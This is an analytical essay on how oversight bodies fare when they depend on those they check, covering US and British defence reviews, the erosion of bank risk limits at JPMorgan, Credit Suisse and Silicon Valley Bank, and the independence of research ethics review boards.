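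Larson and colleagues also call the 2001 and 2006 reviews qualified successes for the Army, and the 2010 review arguably an unqualified one, mainly because the Army kept or gained soldiers and avoided large cuts. The Army could reasonably want to know this, and it shows what the participants thought was at stake.

### What happened to the money and the weapons

Cohen charted each service's share of the budget from 1992 to 2020, with the last few years projected. The 2001 review stressed long-range strike, which is mainly an Air Force job. The strategies of 2012 and 2014 turned towards Asia, where a war would take place largely at sea and in the air. Neither change in emphasis produced a lasting shift of money away from the Army.

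Philip Odeen, who chaired an independent panel that Congress had required to assess the 1997 review, had warned of something like this in April of that year. He wrote to the Secretary that the analyses seemed to concentrate on budget cuts, "largely by service and percentage based", with little influence from strategy. If every service loses the same percentage, their shares of the budget stay the same. Budget shares barely moved, even though the final personnel cuts were less uniform than the warning suggests, with the active Army losing about 3% of its people and the active Air Force about 8%.

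Budget shares are a crude measure, however, because a service can change substantially while its share stays the same. According to figures compiled by Larson and colleagues, the Air Force went from 46 active fighter squadrons in 2001 to 33 in 2014. Special operations forces, which draw on all the services, grew by about half. The Pentagon's internal bargaining also can't explain the steady shares by itself, because Congress sets the final budget.

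A comparison of tasks with forces is more telling. If reviews determined the size of the military, longer lists of tasks should have led to larger forces, or at least slowed the decline. Cohen's figures for Air Force fighters show nothing of the kind:

| Review | What the forces had to be able to do | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Base Force, 1992 | Handle several regional crises | 1,872 |
| 1993 | Win two regional wars | 1,440 |
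| 1997 | Win two regional wars and run several smaller operations | 1,440 |
| 2014 | Defeat one enemy, frustrate a second, defend the homeland, fight terrorists and keep forces abroad | 971 |

The first three figures are estimates based on 72 aircraft per wing, and the last counts only aircraft assigned to combat, so the true fall was probably smaller. There were also good reasons to cut, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and a modern fighter can do more than an old one. The smaller force may have been the right size, but the list of tasks clearly didn't determine that size.

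Weapons programmes provide the clearest evidence, because each cancellation has a date. Rumsfeld used the 2001 review to call for lighter forces that could deploy quickly. The Army's Crusader, a heavy artillery system he later described as the antithesis of such forces, survived the review, but the Pentagon cancelled it eight months later. The Comanche helicopter also survived and lasted until 2004. In 2006, officials debated whether to keep buying three kinds of fighter and kept all three. Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, ended production of the F-22 and cancelled a new presidential helicopter in 2009, before the next review was fully under way. Some observers say he acted early partly because he knew a review was a poor place for such decisions. Congress has separate procedures for base closures and for weapons that run far over budget.

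Budget shares changed substantially only once, in the mid-2000s, when the Army gained at the expense of the Navy and the Air Force because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required more soldiers. The shares later returned to their old pattern. Decisions about the Army's size also came between reviews. In February 2006, the Pentagon concluded that the force was about the right size and endorsed a permanent active Army of 482,400. Eleven months later, Gates announced an increase of 92,000 troops across the Army and the Marines.

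### The two-level game

Cohen's main explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, who in 1988 described trade negotiations as a two-level game. A negotiator needs a deal that foreign governments will accept and politicians at home will ratify. Putnam called the range of deals that meet both conditions the win set. In a defence review, the outer game is between the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, mostly over the total budget. The inner game is between the services, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office, over who does what with that budget. The published review has to be acceptable in both games.

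Suppose three services share $300 billion, and each can block any draft that gives it less than $90 billion. That leaves $30 billion to argue about, so no service can get more than $120 billion. If Congress lowers the total to $270 billion, the only draft that nobody will block gives $90 billion to each. At $255 billion, the Secretary has to overrule at least one service, and cutting all three to $85 billion is the easiest choice to defend.

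The example helps explain why Cohen finds that the reviews with the most impact tended to come with budget cuts, even though less money leaves fewer options that everyone can accept. A modest cut only reduces the room for compromise, but a cut deep enough to rule out consensus makes someone senior choose, even if the choice is to spread the cuts equally. In 2010, by contrast, the Pentagon's base budget was still growing faster than inflation, and critics complained that officials had no reason to set priorities.

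A determined Secretary can also weaken the services' power to block a draft. In the example, if each service knew that the Secretary would overrule it on anything above $75 billion, the amount open to argument would rise from $30 billion to $75 billion of the $300 billion total. Les Aspin, an economist and former Pentagon analyst, led the 1993 review himself, and its two-war rule shaped American planning for decades. For the strategy published in January 2012, President Obama met repeatedly with military and civilian leaders, largely bypassing the usual working groups. The resulting Defense Strategic Guidance was less than a tenth as long as most reviews. It gave priority to Asia and directed the services to stop sizing their forces for long occupations.

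The speed had drawbacks. A former official told Cohen that few people in the department knew the details of the shift to Asia, which made it hard to carry out. The guidance gave no service-specific instructions, so the Air Force could justify many of the programmes it already wanted. It also assumed that Europe would remain secure, but Russia seized Crimea two years later.

A defence secretary's personal involvement didn't always produce hard choices. In 2001, Rumsfeld met the service chiefs and other senior staff several times a week and set up outside panels to examine the department. Some officers suspected that the panels were spying on them, and the review still left the major programmes unchanged.

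Senior leaders' involvement in a review is also hard to measure. Two studies from the same organisation in the same year disagree about the 2014 review. Cohen says it attracted little interest from senior leaders, while Larson and colleagues call it largely the work of the most senior civilian and military leaders. People may remember a Secretary as engaged because the review turned out to matter, so the link between leadership and impact is probably weaker than it looks.

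Besides bargaining, another possible reason for continuity is that some of the same people worked on review after review and thought alike, so they reached similar conclusions each time. Cohen lists 13 people who worked on three or more reviews, often moving between the Pentagon, think tanks and the outside panels that criticised the Pentagon's work.

### The case for small steps

Cohen doubts that the reviews should have changed more. He collected 66 checkable predictions from defence reviews and related reports, and found that 40 had come true, 12 were partly true and 8 were false, with 6 too recent to judge. Most of the predictions concerned slow trends, such as the growth of China's military. They did not include the shocks that determined where American forces went, such as the attacks of September 2001, the insurgency in Iraq and the rise of Islamic State. Gates said in 2011 that the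 Pentagon had been wrong about its next military engagement every time since Vietnam.

Preparing for only one kind of war is dangerous if planners can't foresee the next one. Rumsfeld's vision in 2001 included much smaller land forces, and Cohen argues that the United States would have had an even harder time in Iraq and Afghanistan if he had fully achieved it. A force that can do many things fairly well, with small adjustments at each review, is less likely to be badly unprepared. On this view, the services' resistance was a useful check on a confident Secretary.

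This is a strong argument against large bets, but not for ignoring sound predictions. Planners foresaw China's rise years in advance, and in the early 2010s many members of the House Armed Services Committee agreed that the Navy needed more submarines to counter it. Better forecasting wouldn't have helped them pay for the submarines, because they couldn't find the money without taking it from something else and upsetting a delicate political balance.

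Uncertainty is a reason to keep spare capacity, which Cohen also recommends, but it is not a reason to prefer the existing budget shares. Spare capacity costs money, and under a tight ceiling each service would rather protect its existing programmes. Corrections between reviews can make up for some of this, though they may come late. Rumsfeld approved 30,000 extra soldiers as an emergency measure in 2004, but the permanent increase came almost four years after the invasion of Iraq.

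### The National Defense Strategy

In its defence legislation for 2017, Congress replaced the Quadrennial Defense Review with a National Defense Strategy. The new document covers many of the same topics, including the military's missions, its assumptions about the world, the size and shape of the forces, and investment plans for the next five years. The main difference is that the full text is classified, which in theory lets officials write more frankly about what they would give up. Cohen expected the old politics to continue, because the strategy would still have to satisfy the White House, Congress and the rest of the Pentagon.

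The Pentagon has since issued strategies in 2018, 2022 and 2026, but its budget requests suggest that the split of money between the services has changed only slightly. The Army's share of the base budget fell from about 24% in the request for 2016 to about 22% in the request for 2025. The Navy's stayed at about 30%, and the Air Force's, which now includes the Space Force, rose from about 29% to 31%. One would expect a country preparing for a possible war with China to shift money in this direction, but two percentage points in nine years is slow. Outsiders can't check whether secrecy has made the internal debate any franker.

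### Two British reviews

Britain has tried putting ministers in charge of a review and, more recently, outsiders. In 2010, the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers led by Prime Minister David Cameron, ran the Strategic Defence and Security Review alongside a round of spending cuts across government. The review had to fit a defence budget that would fall by about 8% in real terms over four years, and the Treasury published its spending plans the day after the review. Ministers retired the Harrier jets and cancelled a new fleet of maritime patrol aircraft. American officials usually made such decisions outside their reviews.

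This fits the two-level game, since the cuts were too deep for consensus and the people in charge could overrule the services. But the 2010 decisions weren't final. In 2011, ministers announced a much deeper cut to the Army than the review had contained, and in 2012 they reversed the review's choice of aircraft for the new carriers.

For the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government appointed three people from outside the ministry: George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. They had to work within the government's plan to raise defence spending to 2.5% of national income. Ministers accepted all 62 of their recommendations in June 2025 but left the detailed spending decisions to a Defence Investment Plan, due that autumn.

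The bargaining moved to the investment plan, which the government had still not published in early June 2026. Thomas (2026), in *UK Defence Investment Plan*, blamed the delay on budget difficulties and a lack of strategic direction from the government. ChinaTechNews.com's *Britain’s defence plan amid £28bn funding gap* (2026) reports that a dispute over funding led the defence secretary, John Healey, to resign. The government released the plan on 30 June, more than a year after the review.

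*UK scaling up for a new kind of warfare* (Bahtić, 2026) reports that the plan provides nearly £298 billion over four years, of which £15 billion is new money. If the reported £28 billion gap covers the same years, the new money fills just over half of it. The government set aside £5 billion for drones, while press reports just before the plan's publication said that it would shelve a planned class of destroyers and delay a purchase of F-35A fighters. The government has promised to spend 2.6% of national income on defence in 2027 and 3.5% by 2035, but at the end of June it had not yet explained how spending would rise in between. In October, at least some analysts were still waiting for answers, judging by the headline of Army Technology's *The UK Defence Investment Plan remains unclear* (2026).

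## How banks' risk limits gave way to the business lines

Banks check many of their risks every day against numerical limits. Someone has to decide how to measure each risk, where to set the limit and what happens after a breach, and the trading desk has a stake in each of these decisions. That leaves room for argument, although there should be less of it than in a defence review drafted every four years, because it is clear whether a desk is over a given limit.

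### From the trading desk to the board

Traders' bonuses depend largely on the profits they make. Banks organise the oversight of traders into what they call lines of defence. The first line is the business itself, which often has its own small risk team. The second is a separate risk department that sets limits for each desk or client and answers to the chief risk officer, who briefs the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reports get shorter as they move up, so a desk's thousands of positions may be summarised in one line of the committee's papers.

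A risk limit caps some measure of what the bank could lose. The best-known measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated fraction of days. A desk with a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year, but VaR does not measure how large those losses could be.

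One way to calculate VaR is to work out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days and rank the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR. After two calm years this figure will be low, even on the day before a crash. Banks therefore also run stress tests, which estimate the loss in a specified disaster, such as a 30% fall in share prices.

A limit is a kind of budget for a trading desk. Suppose a desk earns $30 million a year with a VaR of $10 million and could earn at the same rate if it took more risk. Each extra $1 million of limit would then be worth about $3 million a year to it. When the desk breaches its limit, it can cut its positions and give up the income from them, ask for a temporary exception or a higher limit, or argue that the measure is wrong. Sometimes it will be right, since models do overstate risks and selling everything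 in a falling market can lock in a needless loss. But the desk has the same incentive to make these arguments when they are bad.

### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, halved the measured risk of its Chief Investment Office by changing a model. The office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out and traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs the episode. In the first three months of the year, the office's traders increased the net face value of these contracts from $51 billion to $157 billion.

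In January the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers temporarily raised both limits. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model, which put its risk at $66 million instead of $132 million. That ended the breach, and the traders went on adding positions.

The office's staff believed the old model overstated the risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new one. But an analyst inside the office had developed the new model, and it relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. JPMorgan's own investigators later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the markets look half as volatile as they were.

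Other measures still pointed to danger. The office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed as "garbage" a calculation that the credit portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. In May, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

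A new model introduced during a breach may be an honest improvement, or it may have been adopted to end the breach. A bank can guard against the second possibility by reporting the old and new figures side by side for a few months. If JPMorgan had done this, its executives would have seen that VaR fell because the model had changed, and that risk was still far above the limit by the old measure.

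### Credit Suisse and the committee that agreed

Credit Suisse's risk department knew that one client, Archegos Capital Management, was far over its limits for most of a year, but the bank didn't cut its exposure. Archegos invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. When it defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's directors and interviewed more than 80 current and former employees. The bank published the results as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

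Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid it the gains on chosen shares and charged it for the losses. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. Until 2019, Archegos's margin on its swaps averaged 20% of the value of the shares. Archegos then pointed out that a competitor required less, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position as the shares rose. A deposit of $7.5 million on a $100 million position covers only 5% of it once the shares have risen to $150 million. By September 2020, the average margin was 5.9%.

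The bank had two main limits for Archegos. One was a $20 million cap on potential exposure, an estimate, at 95% confidence, of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted. By August 2020, the estimate was just under $530 million. Risk staff had come to distrust this measure, perhaps with good reason, after the bank changed the calculation that January. But Archegos had also exceeded the other limit, which staff found more useful. That limit allowed a loss of $250 million in a severe crash, and the July stress test had projected a loss of $828 million.

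The business proposed a milder test, called "Bad Week", in which shares fell by 20% in developed markets and 30% in Japan and emerging markets. In the severe crash, they fell by 30% and 45%. The business argued that Archegos's positions were in easily traded shares of large companies and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The risk department agreed, and used the milder test from September until February. Even under that test, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit on 1 September.

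In its next annual review, the risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating but raised its exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with the new rating. It also doubled the stress limit to $500 million. Raising the limits after lowering the rating makes sense only if the department was setting them to fit the client's positions.

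Some of the department's arguments were commercial. When it asked for a temporary increase in one of the bank's overall limits to accommodate Archegos, it wrote that a sudden demand for margin could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". This may well have been true, but it did not change how much the bank stood to lose.

After losing $214 million on another hedge fund in March 2020, Credit Suisse set up a committee to weigh the risks of individual clients against the revenue they brought in. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired it together. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. It heard that the business and the risk department had already agreed on a plan, set no deadline, and didn't discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

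By the meeting on 8 March 2021, Archegos's swap positions had reached about $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. The committee decided to move Archegos to margin rules that adjusted as its positions changed, and to ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Nobody who attended could later recall where the $250 million figure came from. The business had already sent Archegos a proposal that called for about $1.3 billion. The rules for Archegos's other account at the bank would have required $3 billion. The head of the business's risk team had seen that figure but apparently never passed it on to the risk department.

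Archegos ignored the proposal and asked for money back. Because its positions had gained value, the bank had to return $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March. The bank could have demanded new margin at three days' notice but didn't. On 24 March, Archegos told the bank that it couldn't meet the next day's demands. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both said they couldn't recall hearing of the client before then.

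The committee's rules explain part of this. They were meant to bring serious disputes to more senior executives, but members were supposed to escalate a matter only if they couldn't agree. The risk department, which was responsible for challenging the business, kept compromising with it, so even the most serious risk wasn't escalated.

The risk staff were also overstretched. When the head of the business's own risk team died in 2020, managers replaced him with a sales executive who had covered Archegos for years and had never worked in risk. The analyst assigned to Archegos in that team had about 100 clients. In the separate risk department, 37 of the 94 managing directors left in a little over two years, most of them involuntarily. An analyst in that department wrote in September 2020 that everyone he would trust to "push back" had left the business's risk team.

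Paul, Weiss found no fraud or ill intent by the bank's staff, and thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the extent of its positions. The inquiry was limited because the bank's directors had commissioned it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on the risks of the swaps business, and that Paul, Weiss didn't address who had done so. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the bank did punish people lower down, removing nine executives, penalising 23 people in all and recovering about $70 million in pay.

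### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank got back within one of its risk limits by assuming that its customers would keep their money there for longer. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, whose market value falls when interest rates rise. This fall hurts a bank less if its depositors stay for years at low rates, because the bank can then wait for the bonds to mature. But most depositors can leave at any time, so the bank has to guess how long they will stay.

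Suppose a bank has $110 billion of bonds, $100 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Interest rates rise by two percentage points, and its bonds, which have an average life of about five years, lose roughly 10% of their value, or $11 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for three years, it can count a gain of about 6% of deposits, or $6 billion, from continuing to borrow cheaply. Its equity then falls by $5 billion, or 50%. If it assumes four years, the gain is $8 billion and equity falls by only 30%. If its limit on this fall is 40%, the bank could get back within the limit by assuming four years instead of three, without selling any bonds. If all the depositors left at once, it would lose the full $11 billion and be insolvent.

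The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, reviewed the bank's failure, covering the period from 2017 to 8 March 2023. It found that the bank had broken its interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were starting to rise, the bank lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, which reduced the measured risk. The Fed judged the change poorly supported. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* describes some support for it, a report by a consultant the bank had hired, which found the deposits safer than the bank had previously assumed. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

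The chief risk officer also left the role around April 2022, and the bank had no replacement for most of the following year. The vacancy mattered because the bank was changing its assumptions while nobody was responsible for challenging them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the bank was already breaking its limits before the officer left. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no incentives for managing risk, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Fed faults itself, Silicon Valley Bank executives for collapse* (2023).

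Outside supervisors could have made up for this weakness. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and management first, but also concluded that its own staff had underestimated the bank's vulnerability and done too little about the problems they found. The Federal Reserve had an interest in the outcome of this review. Its inspector general's separate review, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), recommended, among other things, that supervisors get guidance on considering forward-looking risks as well as current financial indicators.

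### Banks with less capital report less risk

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often limits give way at banks that survive. Researchers have studied this question using the risk figures that banks report to regulators. The more risk a bank reports, the more capital (shareholder funding that can absorb losses) it must have. A bank that is short of capital therefore gains the most from reporting low risk.

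Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested this on trading portfolios, using data from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They counted violations, the days when a bank lost more than its reported VaR. An accurately reported 99% VaR should produce fewer than one violation a quarter on average. Banks had substantially more violations in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In the first draft, Begley and colleagues (2014) estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number of violations.

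Under the international Basel rules of the time, a bank could lower its capital requirement by understating its VaR, even if it was certain to be caught, unless the regulator used its power to withdraw permission to use the model. The capital requirement for trading was roughly the bank's VaR times a multiplier, which started at 3 and rose in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more violations in a year. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million. If it reports honestly, it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million, it needs only $210 million at first. Assuming its losses follow a bell curve, it would then have about 13 violations a year instead of two or three. Its multiplier would rise to 4, but it would still need only $280 million.

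A bank might have many violations without intending to mislead. After a loss, it has less capital, and the turmoil that caused the loss may also make its model, built on data from calmer days, underestimate the next quarter's losses. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used the steps in the Basel rules, where the expected gain from under-reporting jumps but the bank's actual risks should not. Their results supported a causal link between the incentive to save capital and under-reporting, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

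Under-reporting was also more frequent at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain. The World Economic Forum summary *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concludes that the figures are least informative when accuracy matters most. The amounts at stake are large. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), American banks had trading portfolios of about $2 trillion in 2017, a tenth of their total assets. The same paper notes that few empirical studies of such misreporting exist.

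Ordinary loans allow a neater comparison, because large companies often borrow from a group of banks, called a syndicate, and each bank makes its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. Since the borrower is the same, any difference must come from the banks. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) used American supervisory data and found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The pattern also appeared when they compared each bank with itself over time, so consistently optimistic banks don't fully explain it.

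In the 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos found that banks' average default probabilities could differ by as much as one percentage point, which is a lot for corporate loans. Under the standard Basel formula, a bank must hold about $74 million of capital against a $1 billion loan with a 1% annual chance of default, and about $92 million if the chance is 2%.

The estimates might have differed because the banks with more capital were too pessimistic. Plosser and Santos therefore compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans, which should be higher for riskier borrowers. Estimates from banks with less capital explained less of the variation in interest rates, so they seem to contain less information. The bias was also greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more or is harder to disprove.

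Both studies are about what banks report to regulators, and neither has direct evidence of traders arguing with risk officers. They are still relevant to what happens inside a bank, because under the Basel rules banks are supposed to use largely the same estimates to run the business. An executive who presses the risk department for a lower regulatory figure will probably get a lower internal one too.

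### Whether strong risk departments make banks safer

If risk departments give way because they are weak, banks with stronger ones should have done better in the financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study of just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of each risk department's strength from measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

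During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next year.

This could happen even if risk officers achieved nothing, because a cautious board might both pay its chief risk officer well and stay out of risky mortgages. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) gives some support for this explanation. It found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in 2007 and 2008, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk can last for a decade. Causation could also run the other way, if banks that plan to take more risk hire stronger risk managers to contain it. The simple comparison would then understate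 how much the managers help.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with both problems by comparing each bank with itself over time and by using the previous year's index. This comparison removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year. The results are good evidence that strong risk functions and safer banks go together, but weaker evidence that a bank could become safer just by copying the items in the index.

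In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found something similar about reporting lines. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance, such as director independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The same doubt about causation applies, because boards that want to hear about risks are more likely to ask for a direct line.

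The evidence for board risk committees on their own is less encouraging. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting one up didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a good committee helps the board get the amount of risk it wants, which may be more or less than the bank had before, so a committee can be working well at a bank that knowingly takes large risks. A regulator who requires banks to form risk committees therefore shouldn't expect them to become safer.

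### How risk managers gain influence

*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two large British banks. At one, the risk managers designed reports that people outside their field could understand, kept adapting those reports, and stayed personally involved in interpreting them. Executives came to consult these managers about important decisions. At the other bank, risk managers relied more on technical tools that could work without them, and their influence remained narrower. Two banks are too few to establish a rule, but the study shows that a formal right to attend a meeting is only part of what gives someone influence there.

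Risk managers who work closely with a business can lose their independence from it. At Credit Suisse, the head of the business's risk team knew Archegos better than anyone, and he used that knowledge to work out what terms the client might accept. Risk managers who learn more from the traders also depend more on the traders' goodwill to stay informed. They can safely work this closely with traders if someone outside the business decides their pay and promotion, and if they can act when persuasion fails.

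To act on a breach of a risk limit, a bank's risk department mostly needs the power to impose consequences when the breach is ignored. In October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 180 open breaches that clients or traders had caused by new activity, which had been open for an average of 47 days. Another 824 came from market movements and had been open for an average of 100 days. Many of the breaches caused by market movements probably deserved some patience, since nobody had chosen them. But the bank had no set timetable for resolving either kind, so the risk department had to win an argument each time it wanted one closed. After the Archegos losses, the bank imposed strict time limits.

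A risk department can still grant exceptions under a system with deadlines, and sometimes should, but the desk has to make the case for them. It must cut its position on a known date unless it convinces someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the answer. Without a deadline, the desk keeps its position for as long as the discussion lasts, so it gains from every postponed meeting and every request for more analysis. Similarly, a desk in breach gains nothing by rushing to propose a new model if the old limit applies until independent reviewers have approved the replacement and compared the two sets of figures.

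## What happens when research ethics boards depend on the institutions they review

When an institutional review board in the United States refuses a study, nobody at the university or hospital that runs the board can overrule it. Few bank risk departments have that much power. But the university or hospital also pays the board's staff, employs most of its members and earns money from the research they review. The boards are therefore a good test of how well the legal power to refuse a study protects reviewers who depend on the institution they review.

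### Who sits on a board and who pays for it

Congress began requiring these boards in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had failed to offer penicillin to Black men with syphilis for almost 30 years. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The outsider doesn't have to be present for a vote, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Most members of a university board are unpaid faculty and doctors who fit the reviews around their other work.

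A researcher sends the board the study plan, the consent form and any recruitment adverts. At busy boards, one or two members read these documents closely and summarise them for the rest. A majority of the members then meet and decide whether the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the likely benefits, whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the researchers will choose participants fairly. One experienced member can approve some low-risk studies alone, and many anonymous surveys need no review. The board reviews riskier studies again each year, which is called continuing review, and between these reviews it receives proposed changes and reports of unexpected harm.

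Research sponsors, mostly drug and device makers, can instead hire a commercial board, which belongs to no university or hospital. The industry calls these boards independent, although they depend on fees from their customers. They also pay their members. Of seven boards that explained their payment arrangements to the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, four paid per meeting and one paid per study reviewed. None of the seven described paying members for approvals, but a sponsor that dislikes a decision can take its next study to another board.

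### A veto that works in one direction

The board's veto comes from 45 CFR 46.112, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations called *Review by Institution*. University officials can stop a study the board has approved, perhaps because it would cost too much, but they can't let a study go ahead without the board's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for the trials it regulates. That rule was still in force in June 2026, according to *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

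A dangerous study therefore has to get past both the board and the officials. If the board would miss one dangerous study in five and the officials, judging separately, would miss half, only one in ten would get past both. Officials who simply trust the board's judgement add no protection. A second review also stops more harmless studies. If the board and the officials would each mistakenly stop 5% of them, together they would stop almost 10%.

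The veto also removes a way of bargaining, because a university president who wants a lucrative trial to start can't overrule the board. A researcher therefore gains little by appealing to university officials. Middle Tennessee State University, in *Appealing IRB Decision*, goes further than the federal rule and tells researchers not to contact officials at all after a refusal. By contrast, JPMorgan's senior managers could raise a risk limit when their traders exceeded it, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer don't normally need anyone else's consent to approve a Risk Report.

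Officials still influence the board's work, because they decide how many staff it has and where its office sits. The rule requires approval from a board but doesn't say which one, so a sponsor free to choose its board can respond to a refusal by trying another.

### More studies with the same staff

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) found that many boards had a growing amount of research to review but the same staff and budgets. Inspectors visited six academic health centres and gathered information from about 75 boards. At the six centres, the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42% in five years.

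The centres' most recent meetings lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda contained 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to existing studies and 21 reports of harm. That makes 91 items, or about 100 seconds each if members had divided their time equally. Continuing review got the least attention. At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. A member of another board checked the annual summaries to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if no one had.

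The host institutions had a lot of money at stake in the research their boards reviewed. At one centre, research brought in nearly $200 million a year, about a quarter of the operating budget. Several hospitals had put their review board inside the office responsible for winning grants and contracts. A companion study by the HHS Office of Inspector General noted that hospitals were also pressing doctors to concentrate on work that brought in revenue, which left them less time to volunteer for the board. Such pressure can weaken a review even if nobody presses the board to approve a study.

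The inspectors didn't audit individual boards, and they stressed that they weren't alleging widespread harm to research subjects. Overwork also doesn't prove dependence, since a board with no ties to a university could be short of staff too. It is worrying here because the institution that gains from faster approvals also sets the board's budget. The inspector general recommended requiring adequate resources for boards and protecting them better from conflicts of interest. CancerNetwork reported that the office's later follow-up found minimal progress on workload and none on conflicts.

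### Members with a stake in the study

Board members may also have their own financial ties to companies. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed members anonymously for a study published in 2006. Of the 574 who replied, 36% had had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as consulting, research funding or shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*. More than 85% said their colleagues' ties didn't influence their decisions.

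Many of these ties are harmless or even useful, because a cardiologist who advises a drug company may understand heart drugs better than anyone else on the board. They become a problem when the board votes on that company's own study. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reports that a third of members said they had voted at least once on a study in which they had an interest, though this probably means a third of those who had faced such a conflict. In a later survey of board chairs, every chair who had recently dealt with a conflict said that no conflicted member had voted. The two surveys covered different periods, but the members' answers are probably more reliable because they were anonymous and described the members' own conduct.

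Behaviour had improved by 2014, when Campbell's team repeated the members' survey. MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships* reports that 80% of members with a conflict now disclosed it, up from 55%, and 68% always left the room during the discussion, up from 38%. A quarter had still voted despite a conflict. None of these surveys can show whether the votes changed any decision.

Disclosure forms don't catch every conflict of interest. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members for two hours each. Many conflicts involved no payment to the member, because the gain or loss went to colleagues or to the institution. A member might also want to help the researcher or be competing with them. Members often decided for themselves whether to step aside. Almost everyone on a university board works for the university, so if they all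 withdrew whenever it stood to gain, the board couldn't meet.

### Boards that compete for customers

Commercial boards don't have to review colleagues' work, but they depend on sponsors instead. They are only about 2% of the roughly 2,300 active boards GAO counted, but they reviewed 48% of research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had delayed research at universities and hospitals, which may have exaggerated the increase at the end of that period. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, handled 92% of the commercial boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all research on experimental drugs.

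Speed is one of the main attractions of commercial boards. In 1998, they told the inspector general that they decided on a new study in about 11 days, compared with about 37 at the academic centres. Federal policy has also helped them. Since 2020, most HHS-funded studies that run at several institutions have had to use a single board, and commercial boards have the most experience of serving in that role.

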